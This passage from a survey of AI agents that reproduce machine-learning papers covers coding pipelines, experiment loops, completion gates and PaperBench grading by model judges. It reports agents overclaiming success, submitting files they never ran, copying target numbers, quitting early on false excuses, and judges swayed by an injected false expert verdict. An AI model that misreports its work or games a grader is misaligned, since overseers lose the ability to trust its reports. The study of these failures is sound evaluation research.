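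*DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an initial blueprint but makes a new, smaller plan before each round of coding. A planning agent looks at the blueprint, the finished and unfinished files, summaries of the code so far, and any errors. It then picks a few closely related files to write or repair. In the more thorough of two modes, it also sets the order, gives instructions for each file, and lists checks that the files should pass. The process ends when no files are left to pick.

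On five PaperBench papers, DeepRepro running on GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% in its thorough mode, 1.3 points more than DeepCode, and 82.1% in its fast mode. Both modes pick files anew in each round, so the gap between them measures the value of the detailed instructions more than the value of replanning. When the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the work after the blueprint, the fast mode scored 77.6%. Having GPT-5.4 write detailed plans for it raised the score to 81.2%, though some of that gain may come from using a stronger model.

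DeepRepro averaged 75.1% on all 20 papers, slightly above the 73.5% reported for DeepCode. Song and colleagues took some of the baseline scores for the full set from earlier publications and warn that the comparison is not strict. DeepRepro's thorough mode cost about $12.50 per paper and took an hour and a half, while DeepCode cost about $10 and took nearly two hours.

### Are specialized pipelines still needed?

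General coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also read a paper and write a repository, without a specialized pipeline. In the DeepCode paper, Li and colleagues compared their pipeline with general agents on five PaperBench papers. DeepCode scored 85.4%, Claude Code 58.7% and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, 58.4%. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference of about 27 points isn't due to the model. Codex, using a version of GPT-5, scored 40.0%. This is the best evidence that a pipeline was worth having in late 2025, though it covers only five papers and nobody graded whether the code ran.

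In 2026, Song and colleagues used the same five papers and reported scores of 82.9% for DeepCode, 66.5% for Cursor and 61.0% for Codex. DeepCode's lead over Codex was 22 points, down from 45 in the earlier study. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different models as judges, and the DeepRepro paper doesn't specify which models Cursor and Codex ran on.

Pipelines also did better in a test that ran the code. Li and colleagues (a different group from DeepCode's) evaluated PaperRepro, the system from the previous section that borrows code from cited papers, against other systems, with all of them running on Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the performance gap was 80% for a simple agent and 66% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The gap was smaller for the pipelines, at 58% for PaperCoder, 53% for DeepCode and 35% for AutoReproduce.

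Since crashes count as 100%, many of the simple agent's programs probably never ran. This result is surprisingly poor for a model as capable as Opus 4.5. The best systems also had code from cited papers to work from, which may have helped them more than their planning did.

The strongest evidence against pipelines comes from Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, who ran a simple agent, PaperCoder and OpenHands on four models each. They used 30 papers from 2025 conferences and broke them down into 1,491 specific claims about the code. A model then scored each claim from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 1 (correctly implemented) without running anything. These are the averages:

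| Model | Simple agent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |

PaperCoder more than doubled GPT-4o's score but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it made DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly worse. Hu and colleagues think stronger models already extract the specification and plan the work without help, so a fixed sequence of steps hinders them. Hu and Pan are also first and second authors on *ReproAgent*, so they have no obvious reason to play down pipelines. However, PaperCoder is the oldest pipeline discussed here, and newer ones might have done better.

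DeepCode's own results show a similar pattern. Searching related repositories raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores by up to 70% in relative terms but barely raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's. DeepRepro's average score rose by less than a tenth of a point when it could use outside code.

General agents now also have some of the features that the pipelines added. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Claude Code now has separate phases for research, synthesis, implementation and verification. Codex has a planning mode and sub-agents with defined roles. These features may add little for the strongest models. In *ReproBAIT*, replacing a plain agent loop with Claude Code or Codex changed the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by at most 1.6 points on one protein-design tool.

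Most of the large gains reported for pipelines were measured with old models or in unequal comparisons. PaperCoder and PaperCompiler used models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepCode beat Claude Code in a fair comparison, but with a model from 2025. ReproAgent's results table shows a lead of 54 points over a simple agent "with Claude backbones", but ReproAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simple agent used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also gives the simple agent's score as 19.8%, whereas Seo and colleagues report 35.4% for the same agent and model on this test. Of the five pipelines, DeepRepro used the newest model, GPT-5.4, but none used the strongest models available in late 2026.

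Pipelines clearly helped weaker models, and they may still help when a cheap model does the coding, but their developers haven't shown that the best current models need them. A list of requirements to check the code against seems the part most worth keeping, since even the best combination in *SA-Bench* averaged only 0.30 out of 1. A general agent could also use such a list without the rest of the pipeline. A fair test would give a pipeline and a general agent the same current model, budget and related code, and then run the code each one wrote.

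## Running the experiments and deciding when the work is finished

Many of the scores in the last section came from judges that read code without running it. Running the code gives an agent much better information, but it arrives late and is hard to interpret. If a network trains for six hours and finishes four points below the published accuracy, the cause could be a misread equation, a mistake in the data processing, a wrong setting, a fault in the computer setup, or several of these.

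### The loop

Agents run experiments in a loop. They set up the software, run a small experiment, read what went wrong, fix it, run a bigger one, and record the result.

Setup means getting the right library versions, the data and any pretrained models onto the machine. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, some packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. One agent built a missing package from source. When the paper's scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, the same agent used a substitute package without checking it, and the grader disqualified the result.

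The agent next does a trial run of a minute or two. Suppose the images in the invented classifier paper fall into ten classes. An untrained network should do about as well as guessing, so its loss (the error that training reduces) should start near ln 10, or 2.3. If it starts at 9, the code probably scales the images incorrectly or miscalculates the loss. The agent can also turn off the skipping rule and train on a single batch, which the network should soon memorize.

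A small test run that finishes is weak evidence that an attempt will succeed. Salunkhe and colleagues found such runs in 45 of 73 successful attempts (62%) and in 148 of 299 failed ones (49%). When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much compute on it. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was writing the method without ever making such a check. For the classifier, the obvious check is whether the agent's network reaches the published 89.8% without the skipping rule. If it gets 84%, there is no point in testing the rule yet.

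Disappointing accuracy is harder to diagnose than a crash, which usually produces an error message that points to a line of code. The agent has to guess the cause, and it learns most by changing one thing per run. If it changes the learning rate and the image cropping together and accuracy rises by three points, it won't know which change helped, or whether one of them hurt.

Once the plain network is close to 89.8%, the agent can run the full experiment. It should save the command, settings, seed and output of every run, including the failed ones so that it doesn't try the same fix twice.

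### What agents cut when compute is short

Often an agent doesn't have the resources to run the full experiment and has to shrink it. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), agents ran short pilot experiments to pick the most promising candidate program. To fit the time limit, they trained on a sample of the data, made fewer passes over it, used smaller batches, checked the results on fewer splits of the data, and trained one model instead of averaging several. The agents picked the better candidate 78.5% of the time with a five-minute limit, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying the data augmentation made the choice worse, but most of the other changes to training improved it.

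So a five-minute pilot is quite good at ranking programs. Replication usually also requires the size of an effect, and there the cuts do more damage. These are the likely effects on the claim that the skipping rule adds 1.5 points:

| Cut | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| One seed instead of three | Going by the six runs described earlier, a single pair of runs could show a gain anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 points |
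| 500 test images instead of 10,000 | Chance typically moves each accuracy by about 1.3 points, almost as much as the gain itself |
| 10 passes instead of 100 | The network may not have started to memorize the wrong labels, so the rule has little to prevent |
| A smaller network | It memorizes less, so the gain may shrink or vanish |
| Batches of 20 instead of 200 | The share of mislabeled images varies more from batch to batch, so the rule skips more good images |
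| A tenth of the training images | Both accuracies fall, so the published figures are no longer a useful comparison |

Using fewer seeds or test images only adds noise. The other cuts change the experiment, so repeating the smaller version many times would only make the result of a different experiment more precise. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve machine-learning methods, also warns that conclusions from small runs may not hold at full scale. It gave five agents a limited amount of compute to divide among experiments and model sizes. GPT-5.4 used little of it and was the only agent to improve its result, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and its result got worse.

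The safest way to shrink an experiment is to choose a smaller one from the same paper, because it comes with a published result to compare against. For every paper in their test, Salunkhe and colleagues target the published configuration that needs the least compute but still supports the central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, they chose a target of 79.42% accuracy on one set of satellite photos. If a paper has no smaller experiment, the agent can run the same reduced experiment with and without the new method, and claim only that the effect goes in the right direction at that scale.

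### Stopping too early

Agents often fail for reasons other than a lack of compute, though. Failed attempts in the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues used an average of 29% of their GPU budget. On the papers with the largest budget, 96 GPU hours, agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. The four models tested didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini, which cost too much. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test on astrophysics papers, agents often submitted early and wrongly blamed limited compute or an impossible task. This was most common with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are now old.

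Results from materials science also suggest that small budgets aren't the main problem. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), agents failed more often because they left out steps or changed the method than because they trained too little. Tight limits can still matter. In a benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, every task had a four-hour limit, and 24.4% of failed runs had too little time or budget.

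The shortest run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lasted about 65 seconds. The model, qwen3.7-max, wrote a hypothesis, a way to falsify it, and a message that it was ready for the next instruction, then stopped without writing any experiment code.

One cause is the context window. In an article on agents that build software applications, an Anthropic engineer reports that some models start wrapping up as they approach what they take to be their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that summarizing the earlier conversation didn't help enough, and the harness had to start a fresh agent and give it a file describing the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem.

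An agent that keeps working for several hours can still lose track of which claims it hasn't tested. Its context fills with logs and old error messages, and a summary may reduce the list of remaining claims to half a line. Interruptions make this worse. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a project in which agents reproduced finance papers, the researchers had to restart a stopped stage in 91 runs. In 59 of those, a usage limit, a crash or the end of a session had interrupted the work.

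### Why the agent's summary isn't enough

If an agent's own account is the only record, the agent may treat it as evidence. The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the model that audited their logs and outputs found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the audit found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the audit found.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the logs didn't support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it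 had run.

Checking the result directly helps a lot in catching false reports of completion. In an experiment on tasks other than research, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) counted 21 such reports in 56 trials. In six of the 21, the agent had looked where the result should have been, found nothing, and reported success anyway. Checking the actual state at the time of the report let only one false completion through.

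*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward models for appearing to finish, because the reward often doesn't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim of it. On an easy task, a model that claims to have finished usually has. As tasks get harder, the work takes more effort, but claiming that it is done doesn't. If training is part of the cause, different training might help, and Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) have trained an agent called Faraday on replication itself.

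An agent can also report a wrong number by mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from misattributed ones, which an agent did produce but reports for the wrong run, metric or experiment. The search for the classifier's missing details took 15 training runs, each with three ways of reporting accuracy. An agent without a record of where each of those 45 numbers came from could easily pick the wrong one.

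### AiScientist

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AiScientist, a system whose agents keep the state of the project in shared files. A coordinating agent decides what to do next and calls on specialist agents to read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code or run the experiments. The coordinator sees only short summaries and an index of the files. A specialist starts from the index, opens the files it needs, does its work and writes the details back to the shared files.

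The shared workspace contains notes on the paper, a ranked task list, the program with a single script that reruns it, a log of coding decisions and a log of experiments. Agents can add to the logs but not rewrite them. They can revise notes and plans, and the system keeps earlier versions. They can edit the code freely.

In the classifier example, the experiment agent might log that cropping alone gave 88.6%, 1.2 points too low, and that flips were the next thing to try. Hours later, a coding agent with no memory of that run can read the entry and add the flips.

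On PaperBench's 20 papers, with one GPU and 24 hours for each, AiScientist scored 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5. The better of two simple agents scored 20.6% and 22.6% with the same models, an average of 10.54 points lower.

Extra rounds of work don't explain the gain. With GLM-5, the simple agent that takes the model through more rounds scored slightly lower than the other simple agent and cost $54.90 per paper, 11 times as much. AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper.

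Chen and colleagues then removed the file protocol from the GLM-5 version, which lowered its score by 6.41 points, to 27.3%. That is still 4.7 points above the simple agent, so the files account for a bit more than half of the gain, and the division of labor probably accounts for much of the rest. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 data-science competitions, removing the files cut the share of attempts that earned a medal from 81.8% to 50% but hardly changed the share of valid submissions. Lasting records seem to matter more for improving a program, when the agent has to build on what earlier runs showed, than for getting it to run.

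The PaperBench figures are rough because the evaluation was expensive to repeat, at about $832 to grade all 20 papers once. As with the coding pipelines, it's also unclear how much the strongest models would gain. Codex, running GPT-5.5 without the file protocol, scored 29.5% in the same setup, and the engineer at Anthropic removed parts of the application-building harness as models improved.

### The Paper-replication workflow

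AiScientist's files help agents continue the work, but the coordinator still has to judge when to stop. Hans and Bilionis designed their workflow, Paper-replication, so that the agent can't mark a job complete just by saying it's done.

The agent first goes through the paper's source files and makes a list of targets. A target can be a number, a table, a figure, an equation or a pattern, such as errors that fall as the amount of data grows. The agent works on one target at a time. To count as matched, target *j* needs a complete evidence bundle:

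Eⱼ = (ŷⱼ, Rⱼ, Pⱼ, Cⱼ, Gⱼ)

For the claim that the skipping rule adds 1.5 points, the bundle would contain:

- ŷⱼ, the output, here a gain of 1.1 points.
- Rⱼ, the run record, with the command, the start and finish times, any error messages, and whether the run succeeded.
- Pⱼ, the provenance, which links the output to the code, settings and seed behind it, and to the passages or equations in the paper that justify the code.
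- Cⱼ, the comparison with the published result under the target's acceptance rule, for instance that the two gains must be within half a point of each other.
- Gⱼ, the report coverage, meaning the place in the final report where the result appears.

The provenance record also stores hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. If an agent edits its code after the last run, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did in the case above, the code's hash no longer matches the recorded one. The workflow also compares the hashes of new figures with those of the paper's figures, which catches exact copies but not altered ones.

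The completion gate is a set of conditions joined by "and" (∧):

complete = V_spec ∧ V_progress ∧ V_report ∧ (every target matched) ∧ (no target active) ∧ (report PDF exists)

V_spec checks that the required records exist. V_progress checks that they agree with each other and that every matched target has the right kind of evidence. For example, it rejects a purely visual comparison as evidence for a numerical claim. V_report checks that the matched results appear in the report. If any target remains unmatched, the agent can write up the failure but can't mark the job complete. Because agents may still stop early, Hans and Bilionis queued ten follow-up prompts that tell the agent to reopen the files and continue.

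They tested the workflow with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Besides SINDy, the papers were PIFT, on combining physical laws with uncertain data, and the two 2017 works on neural networks for physics, one about solving equations (PINN-I) and one about recovering their coefficients from data (PINN-II). All twelve runs passed the gate, with 158 matched targets between them, but the runs differed a good deal:

| Paper | Targets in the three runs | Typical hours per run | Executions later replaced, all runs | Claims given the same type of rule in every run |
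|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 | 3 | 8 of 11 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 | 11 | 4 of 8 |
| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 | 10 | 5 of 11 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 | 1 | 19 of 20 |

The run with 25 targets counted the panels of composite figures separately. Individual runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours, and repeated runs on the same paper typically differed by a factor of two. All 11 of PINN-I's replaced executions came from one run, which needed 71 executions, while the other two runs needed 12 each. Numerical closeness varied even more, with errors on PINN-II typically differing by a factor of about 14 between runs.

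### What "all targets matched" proves

The main result is that all twelve runs passed the gate. A run can't pass with an unmatched target, so the match rate of 158 out of 158 follows from that result and isn't further evidence of success. The 158 targets also include a lot of repetition. When Hans and Bilionis grouped targets that supported the same claim, they had 50 claims to compare across runs.

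The agent also decided which claims to count. One PINN-II run listed claims from the paper's appendix that the other two omitted, yet all three passed as complete. The workflow has the agent compare its list with the paper at the end, but the agent can exclude a claim by recording why it is out of scope.

The acceptance rules are a bigger problem. The checks confirm that a rule exists and uses the right kind of comparison, but they don't test whether its tolerance is sensible. Some runs treated a PINN claim as a number to match, while others treated the same claim as a pattern to reproduce, which can be much easier.

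The best evidence is the separate check described earlier, in which 37 of 39 numerical results met limits that Hans and Bilionis had chosen. One of those limits looks generous, because it allowed errors of up to 10% in PINN-II's coefficients, while the original paper reports errors below 5% on clean data. One of the agent's clean-data results, with an error of 7.3%, would have failed a 5% limit.

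There was also no control group, so GPT-5.4 might have done nearly as well with an ordinary prompt and the same ten reminders. The twelve runs do show that an agent can produce a result and a paper trail for every claim it lists, though the agent itself wrote the rules used to judge them. The paper trail is valuable because it lets someone else find the weak rules, as Hans and Bilionis did.

A more convincing test would take both choices away from the agent, as Salunkhe and colleagues do, and would ideally rerun the submitted code from scratch. The Anthropic engineer used a second agent as an evaluator, and the two agents had to agree on what "done" meant before the first one wrote any code. At first the evaluator was too lenient. It found real problems but then came up with reasons to approve the work anyway, and its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.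 Gates can also fail, and *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* had to discard two sets of incomplete results that a gate had passed.

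## How a replication is graded

Agents that write their own acceptance rules can make them too easy. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI test behind many of the scores in the earlier sections, instead uses rules written with one author of each of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. The rules list what a full replication should contain. The agent gets the paper but never sees the rules, so it has to work out for itself what to replicate.

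The papers aren't a random sample. Starace and colleagues excluded any that needed several machines, new data from human participants, or closed models such as GPT-4. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

### The rubric

A PaperBench rubric is a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, and the branches below it are the paper's main contributions. Starace and colleagues kept splitting each branch until an expert who knew the paper could check every remaining item in less than 15 minutes. These final items are the leaves, and the 20 papers have 8,316 of them. (The higher count of 8,921 from Liu and colleagues covers 23 papers.)

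Every leaf gets a pass or a fail, and there are three types:

- A code development leaf passes if the source code appears to implement something correctly, such as the rule in the invented classifier paper that skips the worst 10% of examples.
- An execution leaf passes if running the submission carries out a particular step, such as training the network with the rule and recording its accuracy.
- A result match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for example that the rule improves accuracy.

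Result leaves alone would be enough to define a successful replication, but most attempts would then score close to zero. Code and execution leaves give partial credit. They make up most of the rubric, which has 3,674 code leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and 566 result leaves.

Each item also has a weight based on its importance relative to the other items on its branch, regardless of how hard it is to implement. Liu and colleagues instead weighted tasks by difficulty in their own replication test, where a hard task counts three times as much as an easy one because most agents complete the easy ones.

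The score of a branch is the weighted average of the items below it. Suppose the rubric for the classifier paper has two branches. The core method has weight 2, and an ablation (an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method, here by skipping 20% of the examples) has weight 1. The core method has three leaves: code with weight 1, execution with weight 1 and result with weight 2. An agent writes the method correctly and runs it, but doesn't get the published gain, and it never starts the ablation. Its scores are:

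core method = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5

total = (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1) = 0.33

So the agent scores 33% on PaperBench without matching a single result. The score is not the share of findings the agent reproduced or the share of papers it replicated.

The headline figure averages the papers' scores with equal weight. One paper on neural networks for physics has 1,963 leaves and another has 69, so a typical leaf in the second affects the headline figure far more.

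The authors' clarifications make PaperBench somewhat easier than replicating a paper from its text alone, and also mark some parts of the paper as out of scope. Some papers have a second set of notes that only the judge receives.

### Clean replay

The agent must submit a repository with a script that reruns everything. When the agent stops, PaperBench copies the repository to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU, runs the script, and grades the results of that run. A submission without the script gets zero on every execution and result leaf.

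This clean replay catches problems that might not show up in a log. The program may depend on a library that the agent installed by hand and forgot to list. The agent may have typed a number into a results file, or edited the code after the run that produced its best result.

Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for the replay, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. The short run time probably reflects how little the agents of early 2025 attempted more than it reflects the papers.

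A replay shows that the submitted program produces the output, but not that it gets the output by running the experiment. A program that simply prints "91.3%" will print it on any machine. The judge has to catch this, but when it grades a result leaf, it sees the script, the log and the output files without the rest of the source code. Such a program should lose points on the code leaves, where the judge does see the source code, but it might still get credit for the result.

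In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues grade a replication without rerunning the experiment. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to the command that produced it and can recompute accuracies from saved outputs. This saves a lot of GPU time, but the agent has write access to the folder containing its own logs, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they have no check for tampering.

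### The judge

Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a submission meets each requirement. Their standard judge is o3-mini. It grades one requirement (a leaf of the rubric) at a time and is given the paper, the clarifications, the requirement, related parts of the rubric and the relevant files. If the repository is too long for the model's context window, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones. It then writes out its reasoning and gives a score of 0 or 1.

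Repeating this for hundreds of leaves takes about 50 million input tokens and costs about $66 per submission. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

They tested the judge on partial replications of five papers that they had graded by hand. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the leaves passed by the judge that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of the leaves passed by the humans that the judge also passed. The formula is:

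F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the humans pass 50 leaves and the judge passes 40, including 36 that the humans also passed. Precision is 36/40 = 0.90, recall is 36/50 = 0.72, and F1 is 0.80.

The o3-mini judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. OpenAI's larger o1 model reached only 0.84 and cost $830 per paper. The o3-mini judge did best on result leaves (0.94), followed by execution leaves (0.82) and code leaves (0.72). This order isn't surprising, since comparing two numbers is easier than reading a program and deciding whether it is correct.

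The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it was wrong about one leaf in six. These errors don't cancel out, even over hundreds of leaves, if most of the leaves should fail. Suppose a rubric has 1,000 equally weighted leaves, a submission meets 200 of them, and the judge is wrong 17% of the time both on leaves the submission meets and on those it doesn't. The judge passes 166 of the 200 leaves that should pass and 136 of the 800 that should fail, so the submission scores 30% instead of 20%, even though the judge isn't biased towards leniency. A submission that deserved 80% would get 70%.

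An F1 score doesn't show how large these distortions are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends two more useful figures for each checklist item: how often the judge accepts work that humans reject, and how often it rejects work that humans accept.

### Grading the code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version of the test, skips the replay and grades only the code leaves. Grading costs about $10 per paper, and the agent doesn't need a GPU. This makes it popular with developers of paper-to-code systems, and *ReproAgent* still used it in 2026.

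Code-Dev is a weak proxy for the full test. In Starace and colleagues' results for o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so differences in the Code-Dev score account for only about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48 squared). Some of that agreement is automatic because the full score includes the same code leaves. Code-Dev also relies entirely on the type of leaf that the judge grades least accurately.

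Suppose the ablation in the small tree above also has a code leaf, which the agent fails. Counting only code leaves, the core method scores 1, the ablation scores 0, and the total rises from 33% to 67%. Real agents also score higher when only code leaves count. On the full test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves, for an overall score of 21.0%. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication, and the same caution applies to the scores reported for coding pipelines.

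### Other ways to grade

Researchers have several alternatives to a rubric, and each misses different mistakes. For example, one faulty program for the classifier paper might rank the examples once before training, which the paper rules out, but happen to reach 91.0% accuracy, close to the published 91.3%. Another might follow the paper's ranking rule but scale the images wrongly and reach only 84%.

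| Grading method | Wrong ranking, 91.0% | Wrong image scaling, 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with clean replay | Fails a code leaf if the judge notices, but passes the result leaf | May pass the code leaves, but fails the result leaf |
| Unit tests on masked code | Fails if the tests cover the ranking function | Fails if the tests cover the image loader |
| Similarity to the authors' code | Probably loses points | Probably loses few points, since the mistake may be a single line |
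| Agreement with a hidden number | Passes | Fails |
| Performance of the finished tool | Passes | Probably fails |

In a masked-code test, the agent fills in functions that were deleted from a paper's original code. The grader can check them with unit tests, which call a function with known inputs and check what it returns. This takes few resources and leaves little room for argument. But the agent doesn't have to design the program, prepare the data or choose the experiments, and the surrounding code can reveal how the missing function should work. The method also requires papers with working public code. These papers least need replicating, and a model is most likely to have seen their code in training.

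Seo and colleagues compared PaperCoder's output with the original authors' code. This kind of comparison reveals missing components and small departures from the original, but it can penalize a correct program for being organized differently. It also assumes that the authors' repository is correct. Starace and colleagues found that official repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, and didn't expect these repositories to get full marks on the rubrics.

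*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tests how well agents prepare neuroscience data for reuse. Its judges agreed significantly better with human ratings when they had a reference solution written by a person, but the correlation was still only about 0.50.

Checking a hidden number is the most objective method, provided the agent can't find the number. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that in CORE-Bench, which tests agents on rerunning released code, the answers were often readable in the plotting code or in leftover results files. Some correct answers also failed because the task didn't specify how many digits to report. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), one submission came close to a perfect score only after its creator, Nicholas Carlini, corrected several grading errors by hand. On a repaired version of the test,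 the best agent scored 100%.

The other difficulty is choosing the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues use the tolerance given by the original authors, or 5% of the published value if there isn't one. For the classifier, 5% of 91.3 is about 4.6 points, so any accuracy between 86.7% and 95.9% would count as a match. That range includes the network's 89.8% accuracy without the skipping rule, so an agent could leave out the paper's entire contribution and still match the number. For many papers, the tolerance has to be smaller than the effect being tested, because otherwise a match doesn't show that the effect was reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring, for 21 of their 100 papers, that the new method beat a baseline.

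The agents in *RECLAIM* can see the target number, so the auditor has to check where each result came from. It gave 55 runs a score of zero for integrity breaks, such as copying a number from the paper or reporting a different measurement in place of the target.

In *ReplicationBench*, the astrophysics test, each paper's authors set the tolerances, and a task counts as solved only if every value is correct. Experts also read some of the agents' transcripts to look for guesses and workarounds that checking the numbers would miss.

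The last method, which *ReproBAIT* uses for biological AI tools, measures how well the finished tool works and ignores both the code and the published numbers. This is the right way to test whether someone could build a working tool from a paper. It provides little evidence about whether the paper's claims are true, because the agent's tool may work for a different reason than the one the paper gives.

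### How far to trust a judge

Different judges can apply the same requirements with very different strictness. *Beyond fabrication* had two judges grade 30 papers written by AI agents. When each judge repeated its grading, it gave the same result on at least 93% of the items. But on one group of requirements, the first judge passed six papers and the second passed 12. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order when they were grouped by the company behind them.

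The gap can be much larger when the judge gives an overall opinion. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers. One judge model rated 13.64% of its papers comparable to the human originals, and another rated 81.82% comparable. So it's reasonable to compare agents graded by the same judge, but risky to compare absolute scores between studies that used different judges.

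Judges can be too lenient or too harsh. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave a piece of code 4 out of 5 and a human gave it 2. The paper's explanation is that judges reward clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and miss faults that appear only when the program runs. Another judge in the same paper failed an agent because the agent's explanation lacked an expected phrase. The judges in *Neurodata Without Boredom* were also too harsh, and flagged many decisions that the human raters accepted. They agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.73) more than with the humans, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

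Narrow requirements make judges more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the rubric items. Other models' verdicts agreed well with human ones. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts more than repeating the same instructions, especially when the judge had to give a rating instead of choosing between options. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when they grade many items together, because the items interfere with each other.

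PaperBench's design fits this evidence well because its judge makes one yes-or-no decision at a time, but this is also the reason for the $66 cost. Starace and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of ten by merging the lower branches of a rubric and grading each merged branch as a whole. The judge did only slightly worse on the submission they plotted, but they saw poor results elsewhere.

A good enough rubric may make an expensive judge unnecessary. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models given a rubric scored exam answers the same way as the most expensive models. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But an exam answer is much easier to check than a repository. On PaperBench, the small GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of only 0.59 even with a rubric.

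All of these comparisons treat human graders as the standard, but human graders also disagree with each other. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a test on social and behavioral science, three people with research experience graded each step of the replications. Their agreement was 0.591, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If experts agree only that well, it is unreasonable to expect a judge to match any one of them closely.

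### Can an agent talk its way to a pass?

A judge usually sees some of the agent's own writing. In PaperBench, the judge sees the submission's documentation when grading every type of leaf, including any claim by the agent that its work is complete.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much such claims matter. It studied judges that can run code, open files and query databases, which should make them harder to fool. Each judge first graded a set of agent runs normally, then graded them again with one false sentence added, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

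In one example, the judge had to check whether an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. It confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the run because it deferred to the expert. This was the typical error for the two Claude judges. In at least two-thirds of their harmful reversals, they investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

The Claude judges' verdicts flipped more often on runs where they took more steps investigating. This might be because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. The two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern.

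The 40% figure probably overstates the danger from an agent's own report. Brown and colleagues attributed the false note to an expert and put it in the judge's instructions. When they put it in the middle of the agent's transcript instead, it had about half the effect. False claims of failure were also more persuasive than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks, and agents mostly claim success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, a task fairly close to replication.

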